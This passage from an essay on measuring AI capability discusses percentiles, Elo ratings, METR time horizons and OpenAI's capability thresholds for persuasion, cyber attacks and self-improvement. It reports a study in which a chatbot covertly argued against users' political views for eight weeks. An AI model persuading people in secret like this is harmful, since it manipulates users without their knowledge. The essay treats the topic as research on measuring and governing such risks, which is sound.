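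Even in medicine, a trial could randomly assign patients to the system's recommendation or the doctor's and count how many in each group recover. The doctors wouldn't need to understand why a treatment worked, though they would have to be willing to try it. Manheim's problem is hardest to avoid when no outcome can show whose work is better, as with novels or legal opinions.

### Problems that no human had solved

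AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and two of the earlier cases show what such results can and can't establish. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026).

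The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A mathematician can check such an example without relying on expert opinion, just by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

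A percentile doesn't measure how impressive this result is. Every mathematician had a score of zero on the question of whether Erdős was right, so the first to answer it would outperform 100% of the others. A program that beat the world chess champion by half a point would get the same 100%. The mathematical result is more impressive because specialists had worked on the problem for eighty years.

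But solving a problem nobody else had solved doesn't make the solver better at everything in the field. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after more than three centuries of failed attempts, and nobody concluded that he was better than every other mathematician at every problem. The two results also don't test how well an AI system chooses questions worth asking or explains an idea to students.

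Successes also attract more attention than failures. Suppose a company runs a system on 1,000 open problems and it solves ten. No human had solved those ten, but mathematicians given the same list and the same amount of time might have solved thirty others. Finding out who is better at research mathematics would require giving both the same problems and counting their failures as well as their successes.

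## When rank matters and when size matters

AI companies set capability thresholds to decide when to test a model further, add safeguards or hold it back. The 99th percentile looks like a convenient threshold, and the Zurich researchers treated it as one when they linked their Reddit results to existential risk. The argument against using percentiles this way has three premises.

1. What a system can bring about depends on the size of its effect.
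2. A percentile reveals that size only to someone who knows how human performance is distributed.
3. Researchers usually don't know the upper tail of that distribution.
4. So learning that a system has crossed a high percentile doesn't tell us what it can bring about.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three need some qualification.

### Contests

Premise 1 seems to fail in contests. A chess player who barely wins a long endgame gets the same point as one who wins in 20 moves. A lawyer has to convince the jury more than opposing counsel does, by any margin. When two trading programs race for the same underpriced share, the one that arrives a microsecond earlier gets it.

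Rank among the actual competitors decides all of these. As with radiologists, a system at the 99th percentile of adults could still be worse than every lawyer it faces in court. Its opponents can also change while its percentile among adults stays the same. If both sides of a lawsuit use the same model, neither gains an advantage from it, however many human lawyers it outperforms.

The size of a lead matters even in contests, because the better player doesn't always win. Carlsen's 12-point rating lead over his two closest rivals means he should score only about 52% against either of them. With a 400-point lead, he would score 91%.

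Elections depend on both rank and size. The candidate with the most votes wins, however small the lead, but campaigns win votes one at a time, and the effects of their persuaders add up. A chatbot that shifts the margin by 0.2 points could change who wins a race decided by 0.1 points, but not one decided by 5 points.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Sometimes what matters is whether a system beats the particular rivals it meets. This does little to support percentile thresholds, because a percentile in the general population doesn't measure that either.

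### Thresholds as triggers

Researchers don't always need as much knowledge as Premise 2 requires. To find the size of an effect at the 99th percentile, they only need to know how well people at that percentile perform, not how good the best people are. In the power law used earlier, with a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 2, the 99th percentile is 10. A random sample of 1,000 people would typically give an estimate between about 9 and 12, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

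Measuring what people at the 99th percentile achieve helps in assessing a system exactly at that level, but for a system somewhere above it, the percentile gives only a minimum. A minimum is enough if people at that level can already do serious harm, though it doesn't show how much more harm the system could do. Anyone who has measured what those people achieve can usually measure the system in the same units, and then the percentile adds little.

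A more practical reply to premises 2 and 3 is that a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't show what a system can do, as long as crossing it leads the developer to investigate further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses thresholds this way. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may be dangerous. An internal advisory group then reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

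OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows why a warning can be useful before anyone is sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests could not rule out hacking abilities at the framework's highest level, "Critical". After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This finding describes what Astra can do without using a percentile.

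A percentile could serve as the early warning, and OpenAI's 95% mark for persuasion might have worked as one. But how much warning it gave would depend on the tail, which researchers usually don't know. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it matches the one-in-a-million person, and its skill doubles every six months. Getting there from the 99th percentile would take more than three years if human skill followed the power law with an alpha of 2, but about two months if it followed a lognormal with a sigma of 0.1.

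Developers can allow for this by setting the trigger lower, which causes more false alarms. That trade seems reasonable when a false alarm means a few weeks of testing. But even a low trigger can fail if many unexceptional systems can do the damage together.

### A million copies of a fairly good system

Training a skilled person takes years, while copying an AI system takes little more than extra computing power. Copying complicates premise 1, because the combined effect of all the copies may be what matters.

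A system at the 90th percentile of the power law with an alpha of 2 scores 3.2. In a world of eight billion people, 800 million would do better, and the best of them would typically score about 89,000. If the scores measure work that adds up, about 28,000 copies of the system would match that person, and a million copies would produce 35 times as much. A million copies would also outproduce a profession of a million people with the same distribution of skill, whose average score would be 2.

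Canvassing is close to this case, because each conversation is with a different voter and every vote counts equally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) similarly argued that strong persuasion of any kind is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but that a model could produce persuasion at any level up to its own at almost no cost.

Even so, extra copies add nothing to canvassing once there are no more voters to talk to. If a campaign texted ten million voters and 1.7% replied, the same rate as in the midterm campaign mentioned earlier, there would be 170,000 conversations, and more than 800,000 of the million copies would have nobody to talk to.

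A hard proof is different, because a million failed proofs don't add up to a successful one. Suppose the proof requires at least one attempt that scores 1,000 or more, the level of the one-in-a-million person. Whether the copies can produce such an attempt depends on how much their attempts vary. The table assumes that attempts are independent and have an average score of 3.2 in every case.

| How the attempts vary | Typical best of a million attempts | Chance that at least one reaches 1,000 |
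|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2 | 0% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 7.9 | practically 0% |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 210 | about 1% |
| Power law, alpha 2 | 1,600 | about 92% |

A million copies are therefore useless for the proof if they all work at a steady, fairly good level, but they would probably succeed if their attempts varied as widely as in the last row of the table. The table's assumption that attempts are independent is optimistic, because copies of one model have had the same training. If one misses the key idea, the others may well miss it too.

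Someone also has to find the one successful attempt. This is easy in mathematics when software can check proofs, but much harder with a million legal strategies. But mathematicians can sometimes divide a long proof into many smaller results, and the copies could share the work as canvassers do.

The system's percentile is the same in all of these cases. It doesn't measure how many copies someone can afford to run or whether more copies get more done. For a system that anyone can copy, these may matter more than its rank against individual people.

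### How OpenAI graded persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of persuasion risk. It defined the first three by comparison with human content or a kind of human persuader, and the last by what the audience would do.

| Level | What the model's content can match or achieve | OpenAI's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | a low-quality article | negligible, since such articles are already common |
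| Medium | typical human writing, such as a reputable newspaper's opinion piece, or a conversation with a typical person | like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | a "country-wide change agent" | could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | persuading almost anyone to act against their natural interest | a "superhuman" threat that could help control nation-states |

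OpenAI would not release a model that was still at the High level after safeguards, or continue developing one that was still at Critical.

None of the levels used a percentile. The framework's sample evaluations, which had placeholders instead of results, also mostly measured the effects of persuasion, such as donations to charity, how often employees gave their passwords to a fake website, and whether anyone would run code with a hidden security flaw. The Reddit test that OpenAI later published measured rank instead.

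A rank can support a Medium rating, because that level refers to typical human content. If a model's replies beat random human replies at least half the time, they are probably at least as persuasive as typical ones. OpenAI rated o1 Medium, which is consistent with its score in the high 80s. But the score couldn't show how close o1 was to High, because the test didn't compare o1 with anyone who had changed the opinions of a whole country.

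"Country-wide change agent" is also a hard standard to test, partly because the framework doesn't define the term. Such a person's skill, like a famous politician's, is also hard to separate from their fame and following.

Copying also blurs the boundary between Medium and High. Random laypeople in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by 4.7 points per conversation. Over a million conversations, a model that did only as well would have the same total effect as a national speech that moved 47 million people by a tenth of a point. The framework included the point that cheap, moderately good persuasion could affect politics, but it rated a model by how persuasive its content was, however many people it might reach.

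OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its released models.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria and that many of the risks of persuasion needed solutions across society. To qualify, a risk must be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

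Ordinary political persuasion arguably fails this test, since opinions usually change slowly and opponents can answer back. The old Critical level seems more likely to pass, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could plausibly cause severe harm, whether or not any current model comes close.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", the framework's label for risks that need more study before OpenAI can track them. He had seen its inclusion as a strength of the first version, partly because similar frameworks at other companies left it out. His objection seems right, since uncertainty about how to measure a risk is a good reason to keep studying it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting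 the framework again in August 2026, so the 2025 version may not be final.

The revised framework still uses the word "superhuman" in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model can meet in either of two ways. One is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The other, a lagging indicator, is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The comparison with human scientists is meant to give early warning, and the fivefold speed-up measures what the system has done.

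### The same technology in different settings

The framework also requires a risk to be measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for harm. Persuasion experiments may not track it very well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

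Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large in standard deviations and roughly 20 times as large in percentage points.

Both ratios are much larger than the differences among human persuaders. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters were only about 1.8 times as persuasive as random laypeople. If these results apply more widely, getting people into an open conversation about a policy could matter far more than replacing an average persuader with an elite debater.

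However, the two kinds of persuasion also differed in opportunity, because the covert chatbot could argue about the policy only if the person mentioned it. The experiment is good evidence about the combined effect of secrecy and limited opportunity, but it doesn't show how persuasive a covert argument is once it begins.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is fair for everyday chatbot use, but it applies less well to people who go looking for an argument or to scam victims who are already talking to the scammer.

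*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, depending on the model. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

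Campaign costs support this. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, count the cost of both reaching voters and persuading them. According to Simon, they estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Running a chatbot costs very little, but the saving is only a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

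These estimates are from 2025, and newer models may do better. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. For a campaign deciding how to spend its money, an advertisement is a more useful comparison than the average Reddit commenter.

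Tadepalli finds little sign of AI persuasion in actual politics. In that midterm campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The reply rate is stronger evidence than the polling error, because polls can miss for many reasons and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to notice in the results.

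A small effect could still decide a close election. Suppose half of all voters use a chatbot that covertly favours one candidate, and half of those users initially support the other. If votes moved like policy opinions, the covert result might suggest that 1% of the users who start on the other side would switch. That is 0.25% of all voters, enough to move the margin by half a percentage point. A rival with an equally popular and persuasive chatbot could cancel the effect.

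## Scales that could replace percentiles

A better scale than the percentile would show how far apart people are in the upper tail, give the same reading (or one that is easy to convert) when the comparison group changes, and keep rising after a system passes the best human. No scale in use does all three for every task.

| Scale | Distance in the tail? | Same under a new comparison group? | Continues above the best human? |
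|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | no | no | no |
| Log-rarity | only if the tail's shape is known | shifts by a constant in simple cases | no |
| Head-to-head rating | yes, as odds of winning | gaps mostly stay the same | yes |
| Effect in natural units | yes | yes | yes, unless the test has a ceiling |
| Human working time | partly | no, it depends on the people timed | only while some human can finish the task |

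### Log-rarity

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, grade test questions by how few people in the world can answer them. If p is the share of the world's population that succeeds, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in a million is level 6. An AI system then gets a profile of levels, one for each ability, from the difficulty of the questions it can handle.

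A logarithmic scale spreads out the top ranks that percentiles squeeze together, so the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles become levels 2, 3 and 4. But the level is calculated from the percentile alone, so it contains no more information. How much better someone has to be to go up a level depends on the shape of the tail.

Suppose a person succeeds at a task whenever their performance is at least x. If performance follows a power law with a minimum of m, then p is (m/x)^alpha, and taking logarithms gives

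L = alpha × log_B(x/m)

The level is therefore linear in the logarithm of performance. With a base of 10 and an alpha of 2, each level requires about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) the performance of the level below. With an alpha of 3, it requires about 2.2 times.

On a bell curve, the share of people more than z standard deviations above the mean is approximately e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)) once z is large. With a base of 10, this gives

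L ≈ z²/4.6 + log₁₀(2.5z)

Far from the mean, the first term dominates, so the level grows roughly with the square of the distance. For the one-in-a-million person, z is 4.75 and the two terms are 4.9 and 1.1, for a total of 6. Each level takes a smaller improvement than the one before. Going from level 3 to level 6 takes 25 IQ points, and from level 6 to level 9 takes 19. Under the power law with an alpha of 2, each of these steps takes a 32-fold increase in performance.

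Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. That is fair for rarity, which has a true zero where everyone succeeds, but not for skill, because someone at level 6 isn't twice as good as someone at level 3.

Log-rarity copes better than percentiles with a change of comparison group. If practitioners are a share f of the population and nobody else can do the task, then

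level among everyone = level among practitioners + log_B(1/f)

If one adult in 5,000 is a radiologist, a program's level is 3.7 higher among adults than among radiologists. CheXNet, which a quarter of the radiologists in its study outperformed, would be at level 0.6 among radiologists and 4.3 among adults. A program that only 1% of radiologists outperformed would be at 2.0 and 5.7. The two programs are 1.4 levels apart in both groups, although their percentiles among adults are nearly identical. The shift between groups is not constant when many people outside the profession can also do the task.

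Like percentiles, the scale cannot measure performance beyond that of the best human. With eight billion people alive, its highest level is 9.9, for something only one person can do. When no human succeeds, p is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture therefore had no level on the day an AI system found it.

### Estimating what the whole world can do

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate the results. They took questions from five public sources, including international school tests and a British study of adults' reasoning. A model first rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, using a written rubric from 0 to 5. Five models then estimated how many people worldwide would get each question right, given the question, its success rate and a description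 of the people who took the test.

In one example, a question about walking speed had a 19% success rate among 15-year-olds in the PISA school tests. The prompt asked for the chance that a randomly chosen human would answer it correctly, taking into account age, health, schooling and forgetting. Romero and colleagues note that their world population includes babies. They wrote 27 versions of each prompt to check that the wording didn't affect the estimates too much.

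They could not check the worldwide estimates directly, so they had the models predict a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. The average error was about 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren.

Assuming, without a model, that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup gives average errors of 6.8 points on ICAR and 12.9 on TIMSS. The models clearly improved on this for ICAR, but for TIMSS two were slightly better and three were worse. They also did much better for some countries than others. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

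Extrapolating from a sample to the whole world is a much bigger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to all of it. The main ICAR sample had an average age of 26, consisted mostly of students and was about 75% American. The scale is also least reliable for rare abilities, where a replacement for percentiles is most needed, because it is logarithmic and a small error changes the level far more when the success rate is low. If the true success rate is 50% and the estimate is 53%, the level changes by less than 0.03. If the true rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 3.1%, the level is 1.5 instead of 3.

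Each step up the rubric was meant to cut the success rate to a tenth, which corresponds to a base of 10. To check this, Romero and colleagues plotted the questions' estimated rarity against their rubric levels and fitted a line for each ability. The slope of each line gives the base, which was about 32 for volume (how long the task takes a competent person), 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension.

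| Ability | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes over three rubric levels | The same three levels in base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 times | 4.5 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times | 2.1 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 4 times | 0.6 |

A system that improves by three levels in comprehension has therefore passed far fewer people than one that improves by three levels in volume. Anyone who compares raw levels across abilities, or averages them into one score, is mixing different units. Converting all the levels to base 10 would fix this if the fitted bases were accurate, but I'd treat them as rough. Each line is fitted to the averages of at most five levels, and for social cognition it slopes the wrong way, with harder questions coming out as easier. Romero and colleagues attribute that to having too few examples. Language models also supplied both the levels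 and the success rates, so some of the agreement between the two may just reflect assumptions about difficulty built into the models.

### Head-to-head ratings

Head-to-head ratings such as Elo, the system behind chess ratings, need no world population. If D is the rating gap between two players, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%. Turning the formula around gives the gap from the score:

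D = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

The formula also works for pairwise judgements. A reply from OpenAI's model has an 82% chance of outranking a random Reddit reply, which corresponds to a lead of 263 points. The company's 95% threshold for superhuman persuasion corresponds to a lead of 512 points.

Ratings make it easy to change the comparison group, provided the formula holds. If a group of better writers were 100 points above the random commenters, the model's lead over them would be 163 points, and its expected score would fall from 82% to 72%. Converting a percentile would require knowing both groups' full distributions. Adding a million beginners to a rating pool changes every strong player's percentile but shouldn't change the rating gaps between strong players.

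Ratings also continue above the best human, because programs can play each other. Direct games with people become uninformative, since with a gap of 1,200 points the weaker side scores about one point in a thousand games. Testers therefore rely on a chain of players of intermediate strength. This works only if the rating gaps along the chain add up to the gap between its ends, and they don't always, since KataGo lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

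The gap between two players' ratings also depends on how much luck each contest involves. Suppose one player wins 60% of games against another, with no draws. The gap is 70 points. If they instead play matches of 101 games and only the match result counts, the better player wins about 98% of the matches, and the gap is nearly 700 points, even though neither player has improved.

Ties have the opposite effect, making a large difference look small. In the Zurich experiment, the best AI condition won deltas more than six times as often as people did, but most pairs of comments would have tied. Its probability of superiority was therefore only 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. A campaign that wanted to know how many minds it would change would learn more from the number of deltas than from the rating.

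### Effects in natural units

Counting deltas, pence or correct diagnoses is the most direct way to measure distance. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 17.2 pence per person. That figure would have been the same whether the researchers compared it with students, retired salespeople or no humans at all. It could also have kept rising after the AI passed the best canvasser in the world.

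The figure depends on who was listening and what they could do. No persuader could have raised more than £1 per participant, because that was all each had to give. A report in natural units therefore needs to describe the audience and the stakes as carefully as a report in percentiles needs to describe the human competitors.

Natural units such as pence raised, Brier scores and missed tumours also don't combine into a single measure of a system's capability. This doesn't matter to a charity choosing a fundraiser, but it is a problem for anyone tracking AI progress in general, and it explains much of the appeal of percentiles. Converting everything into money would give a single score, but that score would fall as AI lowered the price of a diagnosis or a translation.

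### Task length in human working time

Time is another unit that many tasks share. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed tracking AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. One motive was that any single test is too easy or too hard to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, created the measure, and charts of it are among the best known in the field.

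METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In a simple form, if t is the human time for a task,

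chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately, because a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% averaged across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes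 and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks that long. By May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a suite that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that amounts to tenfold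 growth in a year.

Tasks could be measured by how many hours they take humans, but equal proportional increases in time don't always bring equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

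This supports Lewis's (2026) broader complaint in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that without such a scale, nobody can say whether progress is exponential or slowing down. I think he is right about capability in general, but a manager who wants to know whether an agent can do a day's work doesn't need an interval scale, only a test made of tasks that resemble the work.

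#### Whose hours?

The people METR times are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they had all been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. Measured by the time a programmer five times as fast would take, a 40-hour horizon would be 8 hours. So the horizon, like a percentile, depends on the comparison group, though the conversion is simple if everyone speeds up by the same factor.

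*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between the people timed would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts at which people failed, which METR's averages leave out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did.

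A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured the same models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

METR's older tasks also all had answers that software could check. The November update added some that require judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon in software doesn't imply a one-week horizon in philosophy, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

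#### Task lengths inside AI companies

Companies have started to publish similar figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

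A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, compared with a work week in METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, based on scores on a broad index of benchmarks. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes.

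Part of the gap probably comes from using different people's hours. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An OpenAI researcher who says a task takes three hours already knows the code. A newcomer might need several days, in which case OpenAI's agents would have a horizon longer than three hours on METR's scale. METR's human times also come mostly from tasks that someone finished, whereas some tasks that researchers give an agent may be impossible. These differences alone seem too small to explain a factor of 133, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon poorly predicts what an agent will do in an office.

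A task length also means little without a success rate. In September, an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the company's agents were still failing at more than half of the tasks that would take two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate.

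Time horizons can rise well above anything in METR's suite, but they have a limit because nobody can time a task until someone has finished it, and the hardest tasks could take a whole career. Erdős's question about unit distances went 80 years without an answer, so it has no human completion time. METR also doesn't count a set of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up.

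### Reporting one result in full

Since each scale leaves something out, a good report of a single result gives the effect in natural units, the percentile and a description of the people compared. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide enough detail to write one:

In text chats of about 14 minutes on ten UK policies, AI models shifted people's agreement by about 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, measured straight afterwards. The human comparison group shifted it by 7.2 points, so the AI led by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.1). The AI ranked at about the 99.9th percentile of that group if persuasiveness follows a bell curve, or the 99.4th if it has a much heavier tail. The group was 87 amateurs, selected as roughly the best tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants, who earned £24 an hour plus bonuses and the chance of a prize for persuading well. They had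 to type their own messages without pasting text, while the AI had no limit on speed or length.

The description of the group covers what the STREAM standard specifies. If better amateurs played in a later tournament, the AI's percentile and its lead would both fall, but the 12.8 points would stay the same. The confidence interval covers only the lead, because the uncertainty in the percentile comes mostly from the unknown shape of the tail. Giving two percentiles, each from a different plausible curve, shows that uncertainty more clearly.

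A headline that shortened this to "more persuasive than 99.9% of people" would apply the percentile to the wrong group and understate the AI's ability. If about 5,000 British adults could beat it, as in the earlier estimate based on a bell curve, it is at about the 99.99th percentile of adults.
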